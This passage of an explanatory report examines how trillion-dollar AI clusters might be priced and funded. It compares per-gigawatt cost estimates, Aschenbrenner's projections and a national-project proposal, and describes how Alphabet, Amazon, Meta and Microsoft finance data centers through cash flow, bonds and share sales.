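# Public or private money for trillion-dollar AI clusters

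## What a trillion-dollar AI cluster is and who might pay for it

An AI cluster is a large group of chips, networked to work on one job, together with the buildings, cooling and power that serve them. Companies use clusters to train AI models and run them for customers. A trillion-dollar cluster is a single cluster that would cost about $1 trillion to build, and none exists. The largest site tracked by the research group Epoch AI is a Microsoft campus in Wisconsin. The group's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* puts the site's cost at $85.7 billion on completion in 2028. A trillion-dollar cluster would cost nearly twelve times as much.

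Interest in such a cluster comes partly from proposals for a national project, in which a government would start and direct an AI development effort and bring computing together under it. The money for the computers could come from taxpayers, through a vote of Congress, or from investors, through the companies that build data centers now.

### What the money buys

Most of the money goes to chips and the equipment around them. The chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), sit in cabinets called racks. One standard Nvidia rack is a little over two meters tall, holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, as much as 100 American homes, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A rack in an ordinary data center draws about 10 kilowatts. Fans and air conditioning cannot remove the heat that 100 kilowatts produces in so small a space, so operators run liquid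 through metal plates mounted on the chips and carry the heat to large chillers outdoors. Electricity comes from the grid, from gas turbines on the site, or from both, and diesel generators provide backup power.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) put the typical cost of a data center at $44 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. About $30 billion of that went to the equipment, and the other $14 billion covered the building, its electrical and cooling machinery, construction labor and land.

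A building and its power supply can outlast several generations of chips. The chips lose their value within a few years, mainly because newer ones do more with the same electricity and less because they break. For example, Epoch AI projects that the nine buildings due at Fairwater in 2028 will get about twice as much computing out of each megawatt as the first building there, which opened in April 2026.

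Epoch AI's model of a typical one-gigawatt site converts each purchase into an annual charge that covers wear and the cost of the capital tied up. Every $1 billion of servers and networking adds about $240 million a year, and every $1 billion of building adds about $130 million. The whole site, including electricity, costs about $8.5 billion a year, but this rises to about $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. Because the building outlasts the machines, whoever pays for a cluster must buy new machines for the same building to keep the cluster close to the state of the art.

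### Why builders count in gigawatts

A gigawatt is a billion watts, enough for around a million US homes. Builders describe the largest sites in gigawatts because power is hard to get in one place and largely determines where a site can go. Chip counts are a poor measure of size because chips differ so much. To measure computing power, analysts convert everything into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

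Outsiders can also estimate a site's power. Chillers have to stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph them, and their number and type indicate how much heat the computers give off. Epoch AI bases many of its estimates on such pictures, and *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* says that about 80% of its power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That margin is wide for anyone pricing a site, but narrow enough to make a secret gigawatt site implausible. Epoch AI counts this as one weakness in comparisons with the Manhattan Project, the secret American program that built the atomic bomb.

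These figures are easy to misread because a gigawatt, or a billion watts, can refer to either IT capacity or facility power. IT capacity is the power available to the computers. Facility power also covers cooling and electrical losses, so a gigawatt of it supports fewer computers. Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion is per gigawatt of IT capacity. The same kind of site costs closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, so two reports on one data center can both be correct even if one gives a cost per gigawatt almost 50% higher than the other.

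In late November 2026, the largest AI data center in Epoch AI's database was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI arm of SpaceX. It had 1,246 megawatts of IT capacity and the computing power of nearly 1.5 million H100 chips.

A data center in that database isn't always a single cluster, though. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and are near each other, generally within 10 kilometers. The buildings may not be on one network, and even if they are, several customers may split the machines. A site's cost is therefore an upper limit on the cost of any cluster housed entirely within it, and the cluster may have cost much less.

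### One cluster, one year, one announcement

The phrase "a trillion dollars for AI" can refer to three very different things: the cost of one cluster, an industry's spending in a year, or a sum that a company has announced for several years ahead.

Suppose an industry has five companies, and each builds four sites a year. If each site holds one cluster and costs $50 billion, each company spends $200 billion a year and the industry spends $1 trillion. If one company announces that it will keep up this pace for five years, its plan also comes to $1 trillion. Both totals are accurate, but no single cluster costs more than $50 billion. To build a trillion-dollar cluster, the five companies would have to pool a full year's spending and connect the chips at all twenty sites in one network. The two totals also don't add up to $2 trillion, because the industry's total already includes the first year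 of the company's plan.

The real figures also cover more than a single cluster. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the nationwide rate of investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking at 1.4% of US economic output in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom. *OpenAI On the Road to Trillion-Dollar Spending* describes plans by OpenAI and its partners, including the Stargate venture, for 20 gigawatts of capacity. That capacity is spread over many sites and several years.

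Announced totals are also the least reliable of the three, because builders change their plans. Crusoe, a data center developer, cut one Texas project from seven planned buildings to as few as three or four. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that Fairwater would cost more than $100 billion and be completed in September 2027. By July 2026, with a new building plan under way, it had lowered its cost forecast to $85.7 billion and moved the expected completion to the second quarter of 2028.

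### Where the idea comes from

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, popularized the phrase "trillion-dollar cluster" in *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner (2024) reported that talk in San Francisco had moved within a year from $10 billion clusters to $100 billion clusters and then to trillion-dollar clusters. One of the essays, *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, includes a table of costs. He also predicted that the US government would have some kind of AI project of its own by 2027 or 2028.

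Aschenbrenner said his evidence came from public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. He wrote that "many trillions of dollars" would go into chips, data centers and power across the whole industry before 2030. The trillion-dollar cluster would be a single machine in one data center, and he estimated that it would use about a year's output from the most advanced production lines of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer.

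Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the record for power capacity at a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The leading sites now cost more than the first of Aschenbrenner's three steps but less than the second. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* put the cost of Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves the AI company Anthropic, at $39.3 billion in October 2026. The cost of the Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, was $31.2 billion in November.

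The idea of a national project reached Congress five months after the essays, in a report that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission sent on November 19, 2024. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to report each year on what trade with China means for American security and to recommend laws, which Congress does not have to pass. The first recommendation in the *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) is that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) ahead of others. The Commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains.

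The recommendation gives no price and doesn't mention a cluster. That same week, *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, published in the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, criticized the report of nearly 800 pages for offering no argument for the program and no more detail than the recommendation. It described the proposal as an open-ended commitment that could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. It also suggested that $100 billion clusters might have been unrealistic all along. That doubt looks weaker now that Microsoft is building a site priced at $85.7 billion. The criticism about missing detail has held up better, because nobody can judge whether a program is affordable without knowing its size.

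### Company money and public money

Companies and governments keep their accounts in different terms, and a comparison between them goes wrong easily.

Capital expenditure is money a company spends on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Operating cash flow is the cash its business brings in before it pays for new assets. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus cash capital expenditure. If one of the five invented companies has an operating cash flow of $180 billion in a year and spends its usual $200 billion on sites, its free cash flow is minus $20 billion. It can still build, but it has to cover the $20 billion from savings, borrowing or selling shares.

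Hyperscalers are companies that run very large data centers. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital expenditure of five of them (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) would overtake their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year.

An appropriation is a law that lets a government agency commit money to a stated purpose. An outlay is money the government pays out, often years later. If Congress wanted one of the $50 billion sites for the government, it might appropriate the full amount in the first year. The agency would then sign contracts and pay the builders as work went on, perhaps $10 billion in the first year, $25 billion in the second and $15 billion in the third. The $25 billion outlay is the figure to compare with a company's capital expenditure in the second year. Using the original $50 billion appropriation would overstate government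 spending that year by a factor of two, while counting only new appropriations would miss it entirely.

### Two routes, and mixtures of them

An AI cluster can be funded through public appropriation, where Congress approves the money and an agency buys or builds the cluster, or through private capital, where companies pay from their own cash flow or raise money from lenders and shareholders. Private capital is the main source today. In Epoch AI's dataset of AI supercomputers, industry's share of computing power rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% by 2025. Companies own all five of the largest AI data centers operating in November 2026.

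Many arrangements fall between public and private funding. A government can rent computing from a company, lend to a builder, promise to cover a lender's losses, or buy part of a company. *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service, discusses the last option. Even the Commission's Manhattan Project would have combined public and private roles, because it would have paid AI, cloud and data center companies to do the work.

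The choice among these arrangements depends on what the cluster would cost, including replacement chips, and on whether a government could match what private companies spend. Whether it could match them depends on Congress and on how long the companies can keep spending more than they earn.

The third question is who controls the cluster, meaning who decides what its computers work on. That isn't necessarily whoever paid for them. SpaceXAI owns the chips in Colossus 2, but Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users alongside it. At Abilene, OpenAI uses chips that Oracle owns, on a campus that Crusoe developed. Epoch AI says that at many other sites, outsiders often don't know for sure who is using the computers.

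## How to price a cluster on the scale of a national project

Analysts can price a trillion-dollar cluster only indirectly, by extending the trend in past clusters, working out what a fixed budget would buy, or multiplying a size in gigawatts by the current price per gigawatt. For a trillion dollars, these methods give sizes from about 16 to 100 gigawatts. Most of that gap comes from one assumption about how much electricity future chips will need.

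### Extending the trend

Aschenbrenner's table starts with the cluster on which OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Every two years after that, the number of chips and the power grow tenfold. The right-hand column below gives Epoch AI's figures for real sites for comparison.

| Year | Computing (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cost | Largest real site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | 10 megawatts | about $500 million | |
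| 2024 | 100,000 | 100 megawatts | billions | 100,000 H100-equivalents (September 2024) |
| 2026 | 1 million | 1 gigawatt | tens of billions | 1.5 million, 1.2 gigawatts (November 2026) |
| 2028 | 10 million | 10 gigawatts | hundreds of billions | 3.7 million (projected for January); 2.3 gigawatts at another site (projected for the second quarter) |
| 2030 | 100 million | 100 gigawatts | over $1 trillion | |

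The table depends on two assumptions. The first is the price of computing, which works out at $50,000 per H100-equivalent in the 2022 row and about $10,000 in the 2030 row. Aschenbrenner assumed that a dollar would buy about 35% more computing each year. His guess was close to the actual improvement, which Epoch AI puts at 37%, according to Tech Jacks Solutions.

The other assumption is that chips won't become more energy-efficient, since every row works out at 1,000 watts per H100-equivalent.

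The table's 2026 row has held up well. In August 2026, Colossus 2 matched it on all three measures, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents, 946 megawatts of IT capacity and a cost that Epoch AI put at $35.8 billion. The site has grown since.

The 2028 row looks too high. Epoch AI projects that Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana will have the most computing capacity of any site in January 2028, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents, a little over a third of Aschenbrenner's figure. Fairwater, the largest planned site by electrical power, would reach less than a quarter of his 10 gigawatts. These projections may be low, because Epoch AI counts a site only after construction has started. Some sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so construction may not have started yet on a site that opens in late 2028.

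Computing and power also grow at different rates. A tenfold increase every two years means doubling about every seven months. Epoch AI found that the record for computing at one site has doubled at almost exactly that rate since August 2024, while power has continued to double every ten months.

Small differences in the growth rate greatly change how large the biggest site will be by 2030. If power keeps doubling every ten months from Colossus 2's current level, the largest site will reach 16 gigawatts around the end of 2029, compared with 10 or 11 gigawatts if it doubles once a year. An older Epoch AI study, quoted by Human Progress, found that both power and cost were doubling yearly, and projected that the leading system of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. All of these projections are far below 100 gigawatts by 2030.

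### Starting from a budget

A government is more likely to start from a sum of money. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) calculated how large a training run the US could fund with $244 billion a year for three years. That annual sum is the same share of today's US economy as NASA received at the peak of the Apollo program. A training run is the calculation that produces an AI model, and its size is the total number of arithmetic operations.

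1. About a fifth of the money goes to things other than hardware, which leaves $195 billion a year for hardware.
2. At the price of an H100 chip, each dollar buys 22 billion operations per second. The first year's money therefore buys 4.3 × 10²¹ operations per second.
3. Chips improve by 30% a year for the same price. Three years of purchases therefore add up to 1 + 1.3 + 1.69, or 3.99 times the first year's, which makes 1.7 × 10²².
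4. Chips work twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with the 16-bit numbers behind that price, which doubles the total to 3.4 × 10²².
5. In practice a training run gets about 40% of the rated speed out of its chips, or 1.4 × 10²².
6. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, and multiplying by that gives 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

Berg and Ho then made a second estimate from Nvidia's sales. They valued the AI hardware already in the United States at $99 billion and projected that the country would add about $230 billion a year. Pooling all of it in one project would give 27 million H100-equivalents. They wrote that those chips would perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. At the H100's rated 8-bit speed and the same 40% utilization, the total is closer to 1.8 × 10²⁹, which is still in line with their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹, roughly 10,000 times the computing that went into GPT-4.

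The spending assumption now looks low, if anything. In November 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly data center revenue of $107.6 billion. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing. If the same share of those chips went there, US spending on Nvidia chips alone would be over $320 billion a year. Some of that revenue may reflect higher prices rather than more computing, though.

This method could underestimate the cost of a national project, because a buyer that wants most of the world's best chips will push their price above last year's. Berg and Ho acknowledged that they had left out this effect.

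Three years at $244 billion comes to $732 billion, so this is nearly a trillion-dollar project, although the yearly sum sounds much smaller.

### The missing gigawatts

Power is the weak point in the calculation. Berg and Ho estimated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts. They started from a server with eight H100 chips, which draws 10,200 watts, and added 10% for cooling and other overhead. They also assumed that each year's chips would be 40% more efficient than the last. Those steps give about 18.5 gigawatts, which Berg and Ho then multiplied by the 40% utilization figure to get 7.4.

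That last step is a mistake if the aim is to size the site's power supply. The 40% is the share of a chip's rated arithmetic that a training run gets done, not the share of its rated power that the chip draws. A chip waiting for data still uses a lot of electricity, and the supply has to cover the moments when all the chips are busy. Epoch AI says AI data centers typically draw 60 to 80% of their capacity on average, so even the average would be well above 7.4 gigawatts.

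Colossus 2 provides another check, with about 850 watts of IT capacity per H100-equivalent. A site with 27 million H100-equivalents and 7.4 gigawatts would have only about 270 watts for each, including cooling, so its chips would have to be more than three times as efficient as those in Colossus 2. With 18.5 gigawatts, it would have about 690 watts for each, which is plausible for a mixture of chips bought over three years.

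The price also supports the larger figure of 18.5 gigawatts. Spending $732 billion on 7.4 gigawatts would come to $99 billion per gigawatt, about twice what anyone quotes today. The same amount spent on 18.5 gigawatts would be $40 billion per gigawatt, an ordinary price.

The correction weakens Berg and Ho's conclusion that it would be a while before power held back a national project. They noted that companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired generation in 2027. They argued that the project could have drawn on that with help from the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president require companies to put government orders first. But 8.8 gigawatts is less than half of the 18.5 gigawatts in the corrected estimate. They also cited examples of around 10 gigawatts of generation within a very small region, but the project's site would need nearly twice that. An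 earlier Epoch AI report had found that power plants of more than 3 gigawatts take around five years to build.

Paying for the power plants is a much smaller problem. Berg and Ho put the cost of 7.4 gigawatts of gas generation at about $8 billion. At the same rate, 18.5 gigawatts would cost about $20 billion, or less than 3% of the project.

### Paying by the gigawatt

The simplest way for a buyer with a site in mind to price a cluster is to multiply the site's size in gigawatts by the current price per gigawatt. That price has changed a lot in a year, and published figures are based on different measures of capacity.

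Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimated the cost of a gigawatt of IT capacity at $38 billion in December 2026, down from its November 2025 estimate of $44 billion. Of the $38 billion, servers and networking account for $26 billion, and the building, land and utility works for $12 billion. Epoch AI uses this average for every site, whichever chips it holds.

In June 2026, the investment research firm Bernstein priced a site filled with Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, according to 卜's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. One rack costs $9.1 million and draws 220 kilowatts. A gigawatt supports 3,557 racks, which cost $32.3 billion, and the building and its electrical and cooling equipment add $15 billion. The total is $47.3 billion per gigawatt, 17% more than for Blackwell, Nvidia's previous generation.

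Bernstein's June estimate is per gigawatt of facility power, and the racks use only about 78% of that power. The estimate is therefore closer to $61 billion per gigawatt of IT capacity.

Much of the June price depended on a forecast of memory chip prices. The 72 GPUs in a rack cost about $4 million, and memory and storage cost $3.2 million. Bernstein expected the price of the fast memory that sits beside each GPU to rise from $16.60 per gigabyte to about $53 in 2027. Flash storage had already become 11 times more expensive in three years. By June, storage was nearly 10% of a site's cost, up from 1 to 1.5% in an earlier Bernstein breakdown described in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*.

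Four months later, Bernstein cut its price estimate for a Rubin rack to $7.52 million, mainly because of new assumptions about memory prices and storage, according to 金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026). It now estimates that a gigawatt costs between $34.6 billion and $39.5 billion, depending on the chips. Rubin is the most expensive of the options, which include a chip that OpenAI designed for itself.

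| Estimate | Per gigawatt of facility power | Per gigawatt of IT capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, Vera Rubin, June 2026 | $47.3 billion | about $61 billion |
| Bernstein, Vera Rubin, October 2026 | $39.5 billion | about $51 billion |
| Epoch AI, average site, December 2026 | about $30 billion | $38 billion |

The October conversion assumes that racks still use 78% of the power.

Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles many of Nvidia's servers, puts the price of a Vera Rubin data center at $47 billion per gigawatt (Mujtaba, 2026, *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*). Its price and electricity bill both match Bernstein's from earlier that month, so this probably isn't an independent estimate. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October that a gigawatt costs about $50 billion, including the site and its electricity supply (EconoTimes,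 2026, *Huang Says Telecom Infrastructure Could Support Distributed AI Networks*). Huang has a commercial interest in the figure, because Nvidia sells the most expensive part of the data center.

In both Epoch AI's estimate and Bernstein's June estimate, computing equipment makes up about 68% of the price. Electrical equipment is a large part of the rest. In Bernstein's earlier breakdown, generators and turbines accounted for about 6% of the total, transformers 5%, and backup batteries and similar equipment 4%. A site that can't get enough power from the grid needs its own power station. At Berg and Ho's rate, building one adds a little over $1 billion per gigawatt, and a builder in a hurry would pay more.

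A careful buyer of Nvidia's newest systems should therefore budget $50 to $60 billion per gigawatt of IT capacity. At that price, $1 trillion buys roughly 16 to 20 gigawatts, compared with 26 at Epoch AI's average price.

A trillion-dollar cluster would be at least as large as all 99 AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks, which together have 15.7 gigawatts of IT capacity. BloombergNEF analyst Arnold (2026) counted just over 23 gigawatts of data center capacity of every kind under construction worldwide in September 2025.

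### Why a trillion dollars no longer means 100 gigawatts

Aschenbrenner's last row treats $1 trillion, 100 gigawatts and 100 million H100-equivalents as descriptions of the same machine. They now describe very different ones.

Epoch AI finds that the cost of AI chips per watt is almost flat over time, so a site's cost rises roughly in line with its power. But computing per watt improves by roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. That fits the records for single sites, where computing grows about 3.3-fold a year and power 2.3-fold, a ratio of 1.4.

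Aschenbrenner had it the other way round. In his table, the price of a watt falls from $50 to $10 over eight years, and computing per watt stays the same. His prices still look sensible because the two errors cancel out in the cost of computing, but they don't cancel out for electricity.

The table below starts from Colossus 2 in August 2026, which cost about $38 billion per gigawatt and $32,000 per H100-equivalent.

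| Meaning of "trillion-dollar cluster" | Cost | IT capacity | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion at 2026 prices | $1 trillion | 26 gigawatts | 31 million |
| 100 gigawatts at 2026 prices | $3.8 trillion | 100 gigawatts | 118 million |
| 100 million H100-equivalents, bought in 2026 | $3.2 trillion | 85 gigawatts | 100 million |
| 100 million H100-equivalents, bought in 2030 | $0.8 trillion | 22 gigawatts | 100 million |

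The last row assumes that computing per watt keeps improving by 40% a year and that the cost per watt stays the same. If both hold, Aschenbrenner's 2030 machine would need less than a quarter of the electricity he expected. At $50 to $60 billion per gigawatt, it would cost $1.1 to $1.3 trillion, which is about what he expected.

A 100-gigawatt cluster would cost about four to six trillion dollars, even if a proposal describes it as a trillion-dollar cluster. If a proposal gives the cluster's size in H100-equivalents, it also needs to give a purchase date, because buying the same amount of compute in 2030 instead of 2026 cuts the cost by nearly three quarters.

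### What the headline price leaves out

A price per gigawatt covers the site only up to the day it opens, and the largest expense after that is new chips. Bernstein puts the life of servers and networking equipment at four to six years. Its yearly depreciation figure of $7.9 billion per gigawatt is the full $47.3 billion price divided by six years. This assumes the building wears out as fast as the computers, but it also uses the longest computer life in Bernstein's range.

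If computing per watt improves by 40% a year, replacement chips bought after five years will do more than five times as much work in the same building. An owner who is content with the original amount of computing could spend far less, or keep the old chips running until they fail, but a national project that wants to stay ahead of private companies can't do either.

Electricity costs less than many people expect. Bernstein estimates $1.3 billion a year for each gigawatt, but it assumes a high price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and a site running at full power all year. Epoch AI uses 8.34 cents, adds 14% for cooling and other overhead, and assumes that the equipment draws 71% of its capacity on average, which comes to about $590 million a year.

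The cost of staff to run the building is tiny. Bernstein says the largest data centers need only 8 to 10 employees. That seems very low for a site with thousands of racks, but even a thousand people at $200,000 each would cost only $200 million a year. The researchers who use the building would have a separate and much larger payroll.

Security is harder to price. Epoch AI's cost model includes maintenance, land, taxes and water but has no separate entry for protection against foreign spies. A government project would need guards, vetted workers, and checks on equipment before it enters the building, and it might have to turn down cheaper suppliers. Any figure for these costs is a placeholder until someone publishes an estimate.

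Interest depends on who borrows, for how long and at what rate. If a buyer repays a loan in equal yearly installments, each payment is the price multiplied by r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ), where r is the interest rate and n is the number of years. At 5%, the yearly payment is 23% of the price over five years and just under 10% over 15 years. The loan for the chips has to be the shorter one, because a lender won't want to be owed money on equipment the owner has already discarded.

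### One 10-gigawatt site over 15 years

Suppose a government builds a site with 10 gigawatts of IT capacity at Epoch AI's average price and runs it for 15 years. It replaces the chips after five and ten years and borrows at 5% to pay for the chips and buildings. Prices stay at their 2026 level.

| Item | Assumption | Cost over 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| First chips and networking | $26 billion per gigawatt | $260 billion |
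| Buildings, land and utility works | $12 billion per gigawatt | $120 billion |
| Two replacement sets of chips and networking | same price as the first | $520 billion |
| Electricity | $5.9 billion a year | $89 billion |
| Maintenance, staff, taxes and water | $2 billion a year | $30 billion |
| Security | $2 billion a year (placeholder) | $30 billion |
| Interest | five-year loans for chips, 15-year loan for buildings | $174 billion |
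| Total | | about $1.22 trillion |

The headline price of this site would be $380 billion. Its lifetime cost would be more than three times that, and most of the difference is replacement chips. Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 billion per gigawatt per year gives a similar total, $1.28 trillion, over the same period.

The total depends far more on the chips' lifespan and price than on anything else. If the chips last only three years, the government has to buy five sets, and the total rises to about $1.75 trillion. If it pays Bernstein's June price for Vera Rubin and still replaces the chips every five years, the total is about $1.9 trillion. Doubling the price of electricity adds only $89 billion.

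The government could also rent a cluster. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Huang's figure of $40 billion a year for renting out a gigawatt with the contracts that data center companies had disclosed. Contracts of three to six months paid about that rate, while those of five years or longer paid roughly $10 to $20 billion a year per gigawatt. At the long-term rates, 10 gigawatts would cost $100 to $200 billion a year, compared with about $82 billion a year for the site in the table. The extra money would cover the owner's profit and the risk that nobody wants the chips when the contract ends.

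## How the largest technology companies pay for data centers

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect their combined capital expenditure for 2026 to be between $720 billion and $740 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) calculates that total from the forecasts they gave investors in October. The four companies spent just over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

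| Company | January forecast for 2026 | October forecast for 2026 | Spent in third quarter | Free cash flow in third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $78.7 billion | negative |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion | minus $9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion | $45.2 billion | positive |
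| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion | negative |

Next year's total will probably be higher. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Meta gave no figure but plans to keep "investing aggressively". Fitzgerald thinks the four companies' combined spending will probably reach $1 trillion. In July, the financial data company FactSet (2026) had reported much lower estimates of just over $900 billion by the 2028 financial year, even with Oracle included, but noted that analysts had repeatedly raised their estimates.

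Until about 2024, the largest technology companies paid for almost all of their data centers out of their earnings. They now also spend savings and sell bonds and new shares.

### Cash from the business

A company uses its operating cash flow first because no lender has to approve the spending and nobody has to be repaid. But the company then can't use that money for other things. Alphabet, for example, bought back none of its own shares in the third quarter, though it had been buying them a year earlier.

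Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, shows how a very profitable company can still spend more cash than it brings in. Alphabet's operating cash flow for the quarter was $42.3 billion, and its capital expenditure was $51.4 billion. A company pays for a server at once but deducts the cost from profit gradually, through a yearly charge called depreciation. Alphabet spreads the cost of servers over six years, so it deducted only $8.4 billion of depreciation from the quarter's profit.

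In the third quarter, Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine and added $3.2 billion to its inventory, partly to build AI chip systems for sale. These unusual items lowered its free cash flow, which would otherwise have been close to zero. But to meet its forecast for the year, Alphabet has to spend $63 to $73 billion in the fourth quarter, far more than the cash its operations generated in the third.

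Amazon's gap is larger. For the 12 months to September, Amazon (2026) reported operating cash flow of $168.3 billion, up 29%, and free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion, down from minus $7.6 billion for the 12 months to June.

### The crossover Epoch AI projected

In June 2026, Epoch AI projected from company filings that the hyperscalers' capital expenditure would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. It fitted a constant growth rate to each measure, using quarterly figures from these four companies and Oracle for the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Operating cash flow was growing by about 23% a year and capital expenditure by about 70%.

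With spending growing 70% a year and operating cash flow growing 23%, the ratio of spending to cash flow rises 38% a year. At that rate, companies that spend 72% of their operating cash flow on new assets would be spending all of it a year later. Epoch AI described the date when spending would overtake cash flow as a simple extrapolation. Starting the cash flow trend at a different quarter moved the date between the second and fourth quarters, and adjusting for seasonal patterns delayed it by about a quarter.

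The group projection was about right. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' combined free cash flow at $62.4 billion for the 12 months to September, down from $150.6 billion for the 12 months to June. The later period drops the third quarter of 2025 and adds the third quarter of 2026, so free cash flow was $88 billion lower in the added quarter than in the dropped one. A year earlier, the four were averaging about $52 billion of free cash flow a quarter. If the third quarter of 2025 was near that average, they spent about $36 billion more than they took in during the third quarter of 2026. Including Oracle, which also has negative free cash flow, would make the gap bigger.

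Epoch AI's dates for individual companies were less accurate. It expected Alphabet to cross in early 2027, but *Alphabet postQ* (Kataria, 2026) reported that Alphabet's free cash flow was negative in the second quarter of 2026. Meta crossed in the third quarter of 2026, a year ahead of its trend. One negative quarter doesn't prove that a trend has crossed, but both companies were by then raising their spending faster than the 70% a year in Epoch AI's model. Microsoft, which Epoch AI expected to cross in 2028, still has positive free cash flow.

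If the two trends continued for another year, the companies' capital expenditure would be 38% higher than their operating cash flow, and they would need savings or outside money for 28% of their capital expenditure. If they spent $1 trillion a year, that would be $280 billion.

### Savings and bonds

Companies can also spend their savings. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Meta had over $82 billion in cash and securities it could sell. That would pay for about seven months of capital expenditure at its 2026 rate, or last much longer if it only had to cover the spending that exceeds operating cash flow. A company that spends its savings loses the interest they earn and has less protection in a bad year.

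A bond is a loan that a company sells to investors in pieces. The company pays fixed interest, usually once or twice a year, and returns the full amount on a set date. In its filing for June, Alphabet (2026) gave the terms of those it sold in the first half of the year:

| Currency | Amount | Average interest rate | Average time to repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| US dollars | $20.0 billion | 4.80% | 15 years |
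| Euros | €9.0 billion | 3.90% | 13 years |
| Canadian dollars | C$8.5 billion | 4.35% | 15 years |
| Sterling | £5.5 billion | 5.31% | 31 years |
| Japanese yen | ¥576.5 billion | 2.65% | 8 years |
| Swiss francs | CHF3.1 billion | 1.06% | 10 years |

These came to about $52 billion, and Alphabet's long-term debt more than doubled in six months, to $98 billion. Alphabet sold another $28.7 billion of bonds in the third quarter.

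Some of Alphabet's sterling debt isn't due until 2126. The company can borrow for far longer than its chips last because these bonds are unsecured, so lenders have a claim on the company as a whole rather than on particular machines. But it will still owe most of the money when it has to replace the chips.

So far, the companies can easily afford the interest. Alphabet's interest expense in the second quarter was $1.3 billion, five times as much as a year earlier but small compared with its third-quarter operating income of $40.6 billion. Investors charge more for longer loans, however. Sebastian Mallaby said in *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, an August 2026 podcast with Patterson, that a Meta bond with a duration of about four years paid only 0.4 percentage points more than a US government bond. A Meta bond due in 2066 paid about 7%, or 1.4 to 1.8 points more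 than the government's 30-year rate.

FactSet found that new debt paid for 9% of capital expenditure at the five companies in the 2024 financial year and 32% in the 12 months before June 2026. Their total debt was about $700 billion, so borrowing another $280 billion in one year would increase it by about 40%.

### New shares

A company never has to repay money it raises by selling new shares. But existing shareholders then own a smaller part of the company, and the new ones share in its profits for as long as it exists.

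Alphabet announced an $80 billion share sale in June 2026 and raised it to $84.75 billion a day later. FactSet calls it the largest ever by a company already on the stock market. Of the total, $44.75 billion was for general purposes such as AI spending, including $10 billion from the investment company Berkshire Hathaway. Alphabet planned to sell the other $40 billion gradually at market prices, mainly to cover taxes due when employees receive shares as pay. This frees cash for data centers that Alphabet would otherwise have spent on those taxes. Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of new shares in the third quarter.

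Alphabet's $84.75 billion share sale is worth about 2% of the company at its October market value. At the third quarter's rate of profit, a 2% share of profit is a little over $2 billion a year, while interest on the same amount of debt at 4.8% would be about $4 billion a year. Selling shares looks cheaper at that rate of profit, but the buyers' share has no end date and grows in dollar terms as profits rise.

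Shares can also carry votes, so some founders are reluctant to sell them. Phillips reports that Meta is creating a new class of shares that would let it raise money without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control. Meta hadn't announced a sale by late October.

Companies selling shares also compete for investors' money. FactSet thought Alphabet had sold shares early to get ahead of Anthropic and OpenAI, which were both expected to go public. Anthropic did so in November, raising about $81 billion.

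### Alphabet's $924 billion of promised purchases

A company can also commit to spending long before it pays. At the end of September, Alphabet had signed contracts to buy $924.4 billion of goods and services in future years, up from $707 billion three months earlier, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*.

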